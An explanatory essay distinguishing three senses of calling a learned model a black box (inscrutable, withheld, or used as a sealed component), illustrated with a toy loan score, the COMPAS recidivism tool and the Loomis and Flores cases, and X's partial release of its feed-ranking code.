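# What makes a learned model a black box: unreadable computation, withheld code and weights, or use as a sealed component

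## Three meanings of "black box" and the parts of a learned model

A black box is a system that a given observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. Electrical engineers were using the phrase for sealed equipment by the 1940s. Today it is a common complaint about machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from example data instead of rules that a programmer writes. Training fits the program to the examples by setting numbers called the model's weights.

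People who call a learned model a black box can mean three different things, and often do not say which. They may mean that it is inscrutable, so that nobody can follow or explain its computation even with every number in view. They may mean that it is withheld, because its owner keeps its code, weights, data or settings from them. Or they may be engineers who have built the model into something larger and treat it as a sealed component. They deal with it only through its interface (the inputs it accepts, the outputs it returns and what its supplier promises about them), even if nothing stops them from looking inside.

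*All Boxes Are Black*, an essay on the term, complains that people constantly confuse a box whose structure is unknown with one whose contents are kept secret. One meaning can apply without the other. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its owner keeps the computation secret, although the documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow.

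### The engineer's box

In the original black box problem, an engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals. He may apply any voltage to the inputs and read the outputs, and from this he has to work out what he can about the contents. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), generalized the problem in 1956. In his version, the experimenter first decides which inputs to vary and which outputs to record. He then keeps a log of both, which Ashby called a protocol, and looks for regularities in it. Anything he can learn about the box is a rearrangement of what is in that log.

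One of Ashby's worked examples has a box with two input settings, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j. A log of seventeen moments contains sixteen transitions from one state to the next. Sorted by input setting and starting state, they come out like this:

| Input setting | Next state after f | after g | after h | after j |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

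Wherever the log has several transitions for one cell, they agree, so the experimenter can treat the box as a determinate machine and predict its behavior. One cell will stay empty, though, because no transition in the table leads back to g. Once the box has left that state, no sequence of inputs will return it there to test the missing input.

Anyone who has only query access to a learned model, and so can only send inputs and see outputs, is in this position. Many models keep no memory between queries, so they avoid the problem of states that never recur. But the log still covers only the inputs somebody has tried, and a model with thirty yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible input combinations.

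Bunge (1963) put the idea into mathematics in *A General Black Box Theory*. Each stimulus and each response is a channel connecting the box with its environment. The response is in general a nonlinear functional of the input, so it need not be proportional to the input and can depend on the input's whole course over time. Boxes that transmit a signal perfectly, damp it or amplify it are special cases. Bunge called his theory superficial because it ignores the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli and responses. He built it to find out how far such an approach could go.

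Whether something is a black box depends on the observer. Ashby imagined two people studying a machine that has an input and two interacting parts. A certain behaviour appears only when the input is at α and the second part is in state y. The second part is in state y only if the input was at μ one step earlier. One observer can see both parts and explains the behaviour by the machine's present state. The other cannot see the second part, but she can predict the behaviour just as well by checking whether μ came just before α, so she concludes that the machine has a memory. Ashby did not take sides, because the two observers have drawn the system's boundary in different places and are describing different systems.

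Whether something is a black box also depends on what the observer wants. Ashby's examples already cover all three modern meanings. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, somebody had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. A telephone engineer tests a mass of working relays from outside because he has no good enough reason to dismantle them, though he could. And a very large system, such as a brain, contains so much information that an observer who had all of it would be overwhelmed.

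### Inscrutable and withheld

A toy model makes the criteria easier to apply. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three inputs: monthly income in thousands (*a*), payments missed in the past year (*b*) and years at the current address (*c*). Training on old loans has set four weights, counting the constant:

score = 2 + 1.5*a* − 4*b* + 0.5*c*

The bank lends at a score of 5 or more. An applicant who earns 4,000 a month, missed one payment and has lived at the same address for six years scores 2 + 6 − 4 + 3 = 7 and gets the loan.

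Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recognises two types of black box model: functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and proprietary functions. The loan score is not too complicated, since anyone can do the sum by hand. More importantly, anyone can say what would have changed the result, because a missed payment lowers the score by four points whatever the other inputs are.

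No such statement is possible for a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, because the effect of one weight depends on many others. Having the weights doesn't help much either. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers typically have them and are often the first to ask for an explanation. He adds that what a network has learned about its data may not map neatly onto individual weights, so even someone with time to read them all might not find it there.

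Inscrutability comes in degrees. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the variables jointly relate to one another to models that only meet a light constraint, such as an output that never falls when a certain input rises. She doubts that one definition of interpretability could serve every field. Even a linear formula can be too long to understand. With 3,000 inputs, the bank's score would have the same form, but nobody could hold it in mind.

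Now let the bank replace its formula with a neural network of a hundred thousand weights that takes the same three inputs, and let it publish every one of them. This model is inscrutable, and the bank withholds nothing. (A patient clerk could still try twenty values of each input and tabulate all 8,000 results. She would then know fairly well what the network does, and still not how.)

The bank could instead return to the formula and keep the four weights secret. The model would be as simple as before, but the applicant could not check it. A model is always withheld from particular people, and the bank's own modelling staff could still read this one.

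Withholding the weights can also fail to keep them secret. Suppose the bank's website lets anyone type in three numbers and returns the score, and an outsider knows that the score is linear. The outsider can then recover the constant and the three weights with four queries. Entering all zeros returns the constant, 2. Changing income to 1 returns 3.5, so the weight on income is 1.5, and two similar queries give the other weights, −4 and 0.5. If the website returns only "approved" or "refused", the outsider needs many more queries to find the boundary between the two, and even then cannot recover the scale, because doubling the constant, the weights and the cut-off leaves every decision the same. An outsider who does not know that the score is linear learns little from the four scores, because infinitely many functions fit them.

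Another well-known list, from Jenna Burrell in 2016, has three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Secrecy is withholding, and scale and complexity make a model inscrutable, but technical illiteracy fits neither category. An applicant who has never seen a formula like the bank's cannot read it, even though nobody is hiding it and a schoolteacher could explain it in ten minutes. It seems best to keep "inscrutable" for models that even skilled readers cannot understand, and to treat illiteracy as a limit on who benefits when a model is published. More disclosure would not help this applicant, who needs teaching or an expert to read the formula on their behalf.

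Philosophers often use a broader notion that covers all of this. On Paul Humphreys's definition, which Zednik adopts, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps or states that one could cite to explain its output. The definition correctly makes opacity depend on the person and the time. But it counts ignorance from any cause, so it groups the applicant facing a secret formula with the engineer facing a published network, although they need different things.

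Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* extends the notion further to include the user's purpose. Its example is a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease. She may find a decision tree (a short chain of yes-or-no questions) just as opaque as a neural network, because neither explains the mechanism. Leaving the disease unexplained is a real shortcoming, but the tree is not inscrutable, because she can read it line by line.

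Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy and distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even skilled makers and users may lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the abstract procedure that the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Having one kind does not guarantee having another. A bank employee may know the loan formula without having opened the program that computes it, and may know both without knowing that the program read a corrupted income file last Tuesday. Creel adds in a note that learned models complicate the distinction because they involve at least two algorithms, the one that guides the training and the one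 that the training produces.

### The sealed component

Suppose next that the bank sells its score to a website that compares lenders. The website's programmers send three numbers and get one back. The formula may well be in an appendix to the contract, but none of them has looked there. The score is a sealed component to them because of how they use it, regardless of how complicated the formula is or who is allowed to see it.

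Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, called this process "blackboxing" when it happens in society at large. When a machine runs well, people have no reason to think about anything except its inputs and outputs, so the more successful it is, the less they notice the work that went into it.

Doboszewski and Elder report that Helen Meskhidze, a philosopher of science, distinguishes black boxes, which are objects that exhibit opacity, from black-boxing, a method in which an investigator deliberately ignores details that she thinks do not matter for her purpose. Meskhidze calls the method "ignoration", a word she takes from James Clerk Maxwell. An investigator who black-boxes on purpose already has a theory about which variables matter, which justifies leaving the others out, whereas someone confronted with an opaque object is still trying to find out which ones matter.

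Meskhidze allows two justifications for leaving out details, both from Michael Strevens's work. The details may make no difference to the result, or understanding them may be another specialist's job. Her case is cosmology, where researchers run a limited number of computationally demanding simulations of how matter clusters in the universe, then train a model on the results to estimate what further runs would have given. She argues that the model provides whatever understanding the simulations provide. This argument depends on the simulations being based on known physics, so it would not apply to a model trained on data that nobody understands.

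The comparison website can appeal to the division of labour, since the bank's staff know how the score works. It would have more trouble showing that the details make no difference, because retraining the score on new loans changes the decisions even though the interface looks the same.

Ashby worked out when it is safe to build from parts whose inner workings nobody has read. If the behaviour of each box and the connections between the boxes are completely known, the behaviour of the whole can be predicted. Surprises come from incomplete knowledge of the parts. For example, a chemist who knows only that ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases will not expect them to form a solid when mixed. Complete knowledge of a sealed component would have to cover its response to every input the surrounding system could send, which is not feasible for most learned models. Engineers instead test a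 sample of inputs and rely on the supplier's promises for the rest.

### "Modular" cuts two ways

Engineers call a part like this modular, but the word has two meanings. A part is modular from the outside when it has a clean interface, so that others can use or replace it without reading its internals. Programmers hide those internals deliberately so that nothing else comes to depend on them. A system is modular on the inside when it divides into steps that a reader can follow one at a time. Humphreys made internal modularity a test of transparency. In Creel's account of his view, a complex climate model is transparent when it can be broken down into steps that are methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination.

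The loan formula has outer modularity, because its interface is clean, and inner modularity, because a reader can weigh its three terms separately. The hundred-thousand-weight network has the same interface, but if its weights do not fall into separable groups, a reader cannot study it one part at a time. Outer modularity lets people use a model without reading it, and a network can have any amount of it while lacking the inner modularity that would make reading possible.

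### The parts of a deployed model and who can reach them

"The model" is a loose term. Facchini and Termine divide a learned system into the training sample (the data), the training engine (the procedures that learn from the data) and the learned model that results. A model in use also has settings that somebody chose for running it, and other software that prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs.

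Source code is the human-written program that trains or runs a model. It does not contain the weights. White-box access is the ability to read and change the weights and the internal activity (the values the model computes between input and output). The table shows what each kind of access reveals, using the bank's score as an example.

| Part | In the loan score | Query access | Published source code | White-box access |
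| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture code | The instruction to multiply, then add | No | Yes | Yes, in practice |
| Training code | The program that fitted the weights | No | If the release includes it | No |
| Training data | The old loans | No | No | No |
| Weights | 2, 1.5, −4, 0.5 | Not directly | No | Yes |
| Run-time settings | The cut-off of 5 | Only by their effects | Default values at most | Only if the owner adds them |
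| Surrounding software | The application form and its rules | Only by its effects | If the release includes it | No |

White-box access allows experiments that queries do not. An examiner at the bank could set the weight on missed payments to zero, rerun last year's applications and count the decisions that change. The examiner could also set a weight in the neural network to zero, but the result would be much harder to interpret, so white-box access does not guarantee understanding. It also does not include the data or the training code, so it helps more to explain why a model returns a certain output than why training gave it these weights. Anders Søgaard treats these as separate kinds of opacity.

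The last row is easy to forget. Suppose the bank's web form turns an empty address field into a zero. The applicant from before, who should score 7, leaves the field blank, scores 4 and is refused. An examiner with white-box access to the model will find nothing wrong with its weights. The applicant, with only query access, could find the fault by submitting the form twice, once with the field filled in and once with it blank.

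Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, have a more basic objection to the metaphor. They say it is used both as a diagnosis (nobody knows how the thing works) and as a political criticism (secrecy blocks public scrutiny), and that it encourages people to think everything of political importance is inside the box and would be revealed by releasing the code. They point out that released code can be unintelligible to the public, and that drivers for ride-hailing companies have worked out tactics for gaming surge prices without seeing the algorithm. The point about code is correct, and the empty address field is a small example of something important outside the model. The drivers are weaker evidence, because they have a log of inputs and outputs that is good enough to earn a living by, but they probably couldn't use it to find out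 whether the company offers two drivers the same fare for the same trip.

These distinctions matter for transparency claims, which are statements by a developer, deployer or regulator that a system is open, explained or open to inspection. If the bank publishes its source code, it can truthfully call the loan score open, but the applicant who reads the code learns that the score is linear without learning any of its four weights. If the bank instead lets her query the score, she gets numbers but can't be sure what formula produced them. With both the code and query access, she can write down the formula after four queries.

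## COMPAS: a simple risk score kept secret

Northpointe, now trading as equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help American corrections departments place offenders, plan their treatment and decide how closely to supervise them. Staff fill in a questionnaire using the person's criminal file and an interview. The software then produces three risk scores from 1 to 10, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, plus a separate assessment of needs such as housing or drug treatment. Judges and parole boards have since started using the risk scores too.

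Northpointe treats the calculation as a trade secret. Its manual for practitioners nevertheless prints a formula for the violent score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce. With the notation tidied, it is:

raw violent score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation/education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

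The manual does not give the five weights. The last three inputs are subscales that the software calculates from the questionnaire, using nine questions for history of violence, twelve for vocation/education and five for noncompliance. How it combines the answers into a subscale is also secret. The general score has the same form, with subscales for criminal involvement and substance abuse in place of violence and noncompliance. The software then converts the raw score to a figure from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the raw scores of a reference population.

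The questionnaire has 137 items in all, and critics often give that as the size of the model. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the items measure needs, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Both sides have a point. The violent score draws on up to 26 questions, but they reach the formula as three subscales. (With the two ages that makes five inputs, not six, and an outsider can't tell where the sixth comes in.)

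COMPAS is a custom-built statistical score, not a modern machine-learning model. Rudin and her co-authors describe it as the product of years of sociological study. They say Northpointe calls it logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. Logistic regression is a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Anyone with the weights and the subscale rules could probably calculate a score by hand. COMPAS is the second of Rudin's two types of black box because Northpointe keeps the model secret.

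COMPAS became the standard example in arguments about machine learning anyway, largely because of a report and a court ruling in 2016. In May, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reported that the score wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. That report led to a large research literature on fairness in algorithms. In July, a state supreme court ruled on what a defendant may know about the formula.

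### What Eric Loomis could check

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

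Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Defendants have a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score without the formula. He cited *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed the death penalty based partly on material the defence never saw. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve earlier arrests, and he could dispute any that were wrong. He could also use other evidence to argue that the scores themselves were too high.

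This answer assumes that a person who can check the inputs has most of what they need. In the bank's loan score from the previous section, an applicant who finds a missed payment recorded by mistake can show that it took four points off her score, because she has the formula. Rudin and her co-authors describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who noticed an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score.

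The secrecy hindered the court too. Loomis also objected to the use of gender. He believed that COMPAS counted it as a risk factor, while the State believed that it only compared men with men and women with women. Neither side could prove its version. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate and did not violate due process, without establishing how COMPAS uses it. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She also called it a mistake for the court to have refused a brief that Northpointe offered to file.

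The ruling did restrict how Wisconsin judges use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely outside prison. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the developer has withheld how it weighs the factors, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population.

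Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score. The company, equivant, announced the result in a piece titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, under a headline saying that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The headline is accurate, but the court approved this particular use after finding that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

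The warnings give judges a reason to discount the score but don't indicate by how much, so it is hard to see how a judge could follow them precisely. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, told ProPublica that a high score will in practice make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the instructions. The decision is also narrower than its fame suggests. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so the court never had to consider whether COMPAS would pass the test for expert evidence at a trial.

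### Finding the age term from outside

An outsider with query access could change one answer at a time and watch the score move. Loomis had only a single set of outputs. ProPublica's access was between these two. It obtained scores and criminal histories for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and published the data. This is a log of inputs and outputs in Ashby's sense, but nobody had chosen the inputs as an experimenter would, and many were missing, including the answers to all 22 questions on work, education and drug use. An ordinary regression on such data can easily mislead. If older people tend to answer a missing question differently, for example, the effect of those answers will appear in the regression as an effect of age.

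Rudin, Wang and Coker got around this by looking for people whose missing answers should contribute nothing. In the printed formula, only the two age terms can lower a score. Every other term raises it or leaves it unchanged. Among the 30-year-olds in the data, the lowest score should belong to someone with no criminal history, the least risky answers everywhere else and a first arrest at 30, since a later first arrest also lowers the score. For that person the subscales contribute zero, leaving only the age terms. In a plot of everyone's raw score against age, the lowest points across the ages should therefore show the contribution of age, even if unknown answers have raised many of the other points.

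The method works only if the data contain such a person at most ages. The researchers could confirm this directly for criminal involvement, where they had all four inputs, and roughly for violence (eight of nine inputs) and noncompliance (three of five). For work, education and drug use, they had to argue that the least risky answers, such as having a job, are common enough for such people to appear in the data.

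If the printed formula were correct, the bottom edge would be a straight line whose slope was the sum of the two age weights. Instead, it is a curve that flattens with age. Random noise can't plausibly explain this, because a program computes the scores and, typing errors aside, the same answers should always give the same result.

To go further, the researchers dropped the straight line and kept three weaker assumptions: that each input contributes its own separate term, that no term except the age terms is ever negative, and that the lowest score at any age belongs to a person whose first arrest was at that age and whose subscales are all zero. They removed fewer than ten people per score whose recorded ages looked wrong. Then they fitted a linear spline, a chain of straight segments, to the edge, using 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent one. The general score's age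 term came out as:

- up to age 33.27: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from 33.27 to 49.82: −0.033 × age − 0.961
- from 49.82: −0.021 × age − 1.534

At age 20, this gives −0.056 × 20 − 0.181 = −1.30. The table compares the spline with a straight line that extends its segment for the youngest ages.

| Age | Fitted age term | Youngest segment extended | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | −1.30 | −1.30 | 0 |
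| 40 | −2.28 | −2.42 | 0.14 |
| 60 | −2.79 | −3.54 | 0.75 |

The 2018 preprint of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker) has slightly different coefficients, which give −2.24 at age 40. With either set of coefficients, the gap at 40 is small. The bend is much clearer at 60. In the violent score the bend comes early, and the fitted term falls by about 0.61 between the ages of 18 and 21, as much as it falls between 35 and 50.

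Strictly speaking, the edge shows the two age terms added together, because the people on it have the same value for both. Only the company has the true formula, so the researchers could not verify the result directly and tried an indirect check. They subtracted the fitted age spline from everyone's general score and trained several models to predict the remainder from criminal history, once with age as an extra input and once without. Adding age hardly helped, and in the best model it cut the typical error from 0.513 to 0.507. This suggests that the spline had already captured what age contributes.

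Northpointe found that both versions of each model in this check included age at first arrest, so the "without age" models still contained a good proxy for age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that they could find no effect of age at first arrest on the score, but this doesn't really answer the objection that the variable could stand in for age. The curved edge is still good evidence without the check.

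### What this does to the finding on race

ProPublica had also run a regression to see whether age, sex and criminal history could account for the higher scores of black defendants. It found that race still had a large effect after controlling for them. That conclusion is reliable only if the regression handled age well. The preprint wrongly says that ProPublica assumed a linear relationship between age and score. The published version corrects this, saying that ProPublica sorted people into three broad age bins and treated everybody in a bin alike. Anyone could catch the preprint's mistake, because ProPublica had put its code online.

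Age bins work badly when the score changes steeply with age. The median age at assessment in the Broward data is 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The fitted spline gives −1.69 for age 27 and −2.03 for age 33, so the younger person scores about a third of a point higher for age alone. A regression that puts both ages in one bin cannot attribute this difference to age, and some of it will appear as an effect of race because race and age are correlated in the data.

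The researchers first removed their own age term from the general score. Adding race to the best model of the remainder reduced the typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

It seems clear that ProPublica's regression does not show an effect of race beyond age. The broader conclusion about COMPAS is less secure. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation, so much of it presumably comes from questionnaire answers that no outsider has. One question asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers could easily be related to race. Criminal history may also have seemed less important partly because the researchers counted charges, while Northpointe pointed out that the subscales count arrests. When the researchers redid the analysis with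 arrests, the plot of criminal history showed a clearer edge, so criminal history may matter more than their article suggested.

ProPublica's original finding, the unequal rate of false alarms, does not depend on the shape of the age curve. Rudin and her co-authors answer it by showing that a trivial rule has the same flaw. A rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else has a false alarm rate about 10% higher for black defendants, because they are younger on average. But the gap is larger for COMPAS, and it is still only a suggestion that age and other features explain all of it. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reject ProPublica's statistics more generally and conclude that ProPublica failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Publishing the formula would show how the score uses age, but not whether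 it is fair to use age when one group is younger than another.

### Whether a secret formula predicts any better

The usual argument for trade secrecy is that companies will not pay for research if competitors can copy the results. Rudin and her co-authors accept this as reasonable for a firm that has put years of work into a product, but they deny that the courts need the product.

The best-known comparison is by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in a 2018 article in *Science Advances*. Criminal Legal News reports that people without training, given seven details about a defendant, predicted reoffending correctly 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also tried a scale with only two inputs, and it did about as well as COMPAS.

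The developer, equivant, replied that the researchers had probably built and tested the short scale on the same data, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy. This objection is weak because a scale with two inputs is unlikely to fit much of the chance variation in a sample. A fairer objection is that a scale tested in one Florida county may fail elsewhere, but Wisconsin was using COMPAS without a local validation. The company also argued that the result was good news because it confirmed that COMPAS reaches the accepted standard of 0.70 for AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't). COMPAS may meet that standard, but this is no reason to pay for a secret formula if a scale with two inputs does as well.

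Elaine Angelino and colleagues, Rudin among them, developed a method called CORELS that searches for very short rules. One rule it found predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker, simple models of this kind are as accurate as complicated machine learning on several sets of criminal records, including Broward's. They don't recommend this particular rule, but they print it because readers can see at once what they might object to, such as its different treatment of a man and a woman of 20 with identical records. The Wisconsin judges had similar evidence about the accuracy of simple models available to them. A footnote in Abrahamson's opinion cites a 2014 study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior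 arrests together did as well as COMPAS.

Rudin's case against secret models in high-stakes decisions rests mainly on the argument that the harms of secrecy are harder to excuse if it brings no gain in accuracy. The harm she and her co-authors stress most is undetected error. They warn that with over a hundred questions, even a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. This somewhat overstates the problem. If errors are independent, about three in four forms would have at least one wrong answer among the 137 questions. Only 23% would have one among the 26 questions behind the violent score, though that is still a lot of people.

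The Broward data contain some apparent errors. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, received the lowest possible violent score of 1. Nothing in the printed formula could offset that record, so the researchers suspect that somebody entered data wrongly or left some out, but they cannot be sure without the full formula. When a formula is published, other people can repeat the calculation and find such mistakes, though publication does not prevent them. In California, a mistyped entry in a simple scoring system led to the release of a man who went on to kill a bystander.

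A judge also needs to know what a score already includes. The COMPAS risk scores leave out the current charge, so a person with no record who faces a kidnapping charge can get a score of 1. A judge who wants to give a defendant credit for completing a drug programme cannot tell how much that should offset a score of 7.

### The developer's reply and the commentaries

The *Harvard Data Science Review*, which published the reconstruction, invited responses, and Rudin and colleagues quote and answer them in their rejoinder. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for Northpointe, said that the formula in the manual was clearly informal and that a guide for practitioners was no place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. This comes close to conceding the main finding, that the score does not change linearly with age. Rudin and colleagues ask how anybody was supposed to know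 the formula was informal: "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" Their argument is stronger, because the printed formula correctly lists the inputs to the violent score but would mislead a reader who took it literally about how the score changes with age.

Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. The rejoinder answers that "agency" does not include the person being scored. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Loomis hearing, where the State's lawyer could not say for certain how COMPAS handles gender. Perhaps the corrections department knew, but nobody asked it. The law professor Brandon Garrett writes in his commentary that the Wisconsin court left judges to decide how much to trust the score, although they understand it no better than the defence does.

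Northpointe also accused the paper of conflating complexity of method, complexity of model, interpretability and secrecy. This is partly fair. The paper uses "black box" both for COMPAS, which is withheld, and for machine-learning models that are inscrutable, and publication would solve the problem only for COMPAS. The paper has a good answer on method, though. CORELS is an elaborate search procedure, but the rule it finds fits in a sentence, and only the rule is applied to defendants.

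The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova doubted how much simplicity would help. She argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to spot in a simple model than in a black box, and cited studies that had used very simple statistics to expose unfairness in health-care and face-analysis software. The authors answer that a readable model also helps people catch typing errors and combine a score with other facts. This is true, but they concede that an outsider can sometimes establish unequal treatment without reading the model. Sarah Desmarais, who studies risk assessment, thought COMPAS was getting too much attention, given how many less flawed tools exist.

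### Who has seen the formula since

COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) examines how it performs at a jail in New Mexico. More than 60 American jurisdictions use some risk assessment tool before trial. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. Lu (2025) finds that precedent on such tools is still limited and treats the Wisconsin ruling as the basic framework, though it is binding only in that state.

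In a later case, *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe in February 2021 to produce the regression models for its general and violent scores and the data behind them. Prisoners serving life sentences for crimes they had committed as juveniles had sued New York's parole board, arguing that it relied on COMPAS without knowing how the score treats youth. One of them, aged 26, had a high score for violence and a conviction from when he was thirteen.

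The prisoners' lawyers wanted Cynthia Rudin to examine the material as their expert. Northpointe objected that this would threaten its "very existence", since she had said publicly that somebody should put it out of business. The court overruled the objection. It found her review essential to the case and saw little commercial risk, because she had never worked for a competitor and would be under a confidentiality order.

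Under the order, eight named lawyers may read the models, and experts may read them only if the company consents or the court rules against it. The prisoners may not see the models or discuss them with their lawyers, nobody may file them publicly, and everyone must return or destroy their copies when the case ends. On these terms, the court let a researcher read the formula she had tried to infer from outside, but she may tell almost no one what it contains. The case was still open two years after the court first ordered disclosure (*Flores v. Stanford*, 2023).

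In *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* (2024), Chan proposes a compromise that would give defendants information directly. She argues that early American courts protected secrets only as far as was necessary to encourage invention, and left competitors free to learn from what others had made. Under her proposal, a company could keep the algorithm secret but not the information around it, such as the training data, performance statistics and a description of the method. Loomis could then have seen how well the score performed and for whom. He would still not have had the weights, which Rodríguez would have needed to show how the error on his form had affected his score. However, COMPAS is a regression with a handful of inputs, so an expert with the training data and a description of the method could probably fit a close approximation, and Chan's compromise might therefore reveal most of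 the secret.

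## X's recommendation system: published code without the model

COMPAS is a simple formula that its owner keeps secret. By contrast, X (formerly Twitter) has since 2023 published hundreds of thousands of lines of the code behind "For You", its default feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. But no release has included the trained model that ranks those posts on the live site.

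### How a post gets its place

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) describe four stages in the 2025 version of the system, and later versions work in much the same way. Candidate sourcing collects about 1,700 posts that the user might want to see. Ranking gives each one a score. Filtering, which happens partly before and partly after ranking, removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that X has flagged as unsafe. Mixing assembles the timeline and adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

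In the ranking stage, a neural network predicts how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, report it and so on. The code multiplies each probability by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

score = Σ (coefficient × probability of the action)

X calls the coefficients "weights", which can be confusing because the neural network has its own, far more numerous weights. The coefficients are a few dozen constants in a configuration file.

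*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists coefficients that X published in August 2026. The table applies four of them to an imaginary post, using invented probabilities.

| Action | Probability | Coefficient | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.005 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Copy the link | 0.001 | 20 | 0.020 |
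| Report | 0.00002 | −234 | −0.005 |

The post scores about 0.060. If the viewer does not follow the author, the code multiplies this by 0.75, which gives 0.045. Anyone can do this arithmetic with the published coefficients, but nobody outside X can fill in the second column for a real post, because the probabilities come from the neural network and vary by viewer.

The coefficients multiply the chance that one viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and said that one report cancels 468 likes, so X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. X puts the average chance of a report at less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so on average the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, points out that organised reporting could still hurt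 a post through moderation or future training, which this formula does not cover.

### What X published, and when

Twitter released its first code on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk, who had bought the company five months earlier, wrote that any interested person could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers, jeers, confusion*, called the release "portions" of the algorithm, which was fair. One repository contained the services that assemble the feed. A second, whose introduction Ecosyste.ms reproduces, contained code for some of the machine-learning models, including the Heavy Ranker, the neural network that scored posts. An introductory file listed the coefficients. But *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found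 that the model weights, the data and several key parameters were missing.

In September 2025, X updated the main repository with a single change that added 65,319 lines. Much of the interesting code connects the feed to Grok, a large language model from Musk's company xAI. X invited outsiders to suggest improvements but left out the top-level build files they would have needed to compile all the code. It also left out the ranking models. All thirty coefficients had a default value of 0, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must have been setting the real values somewhere else.

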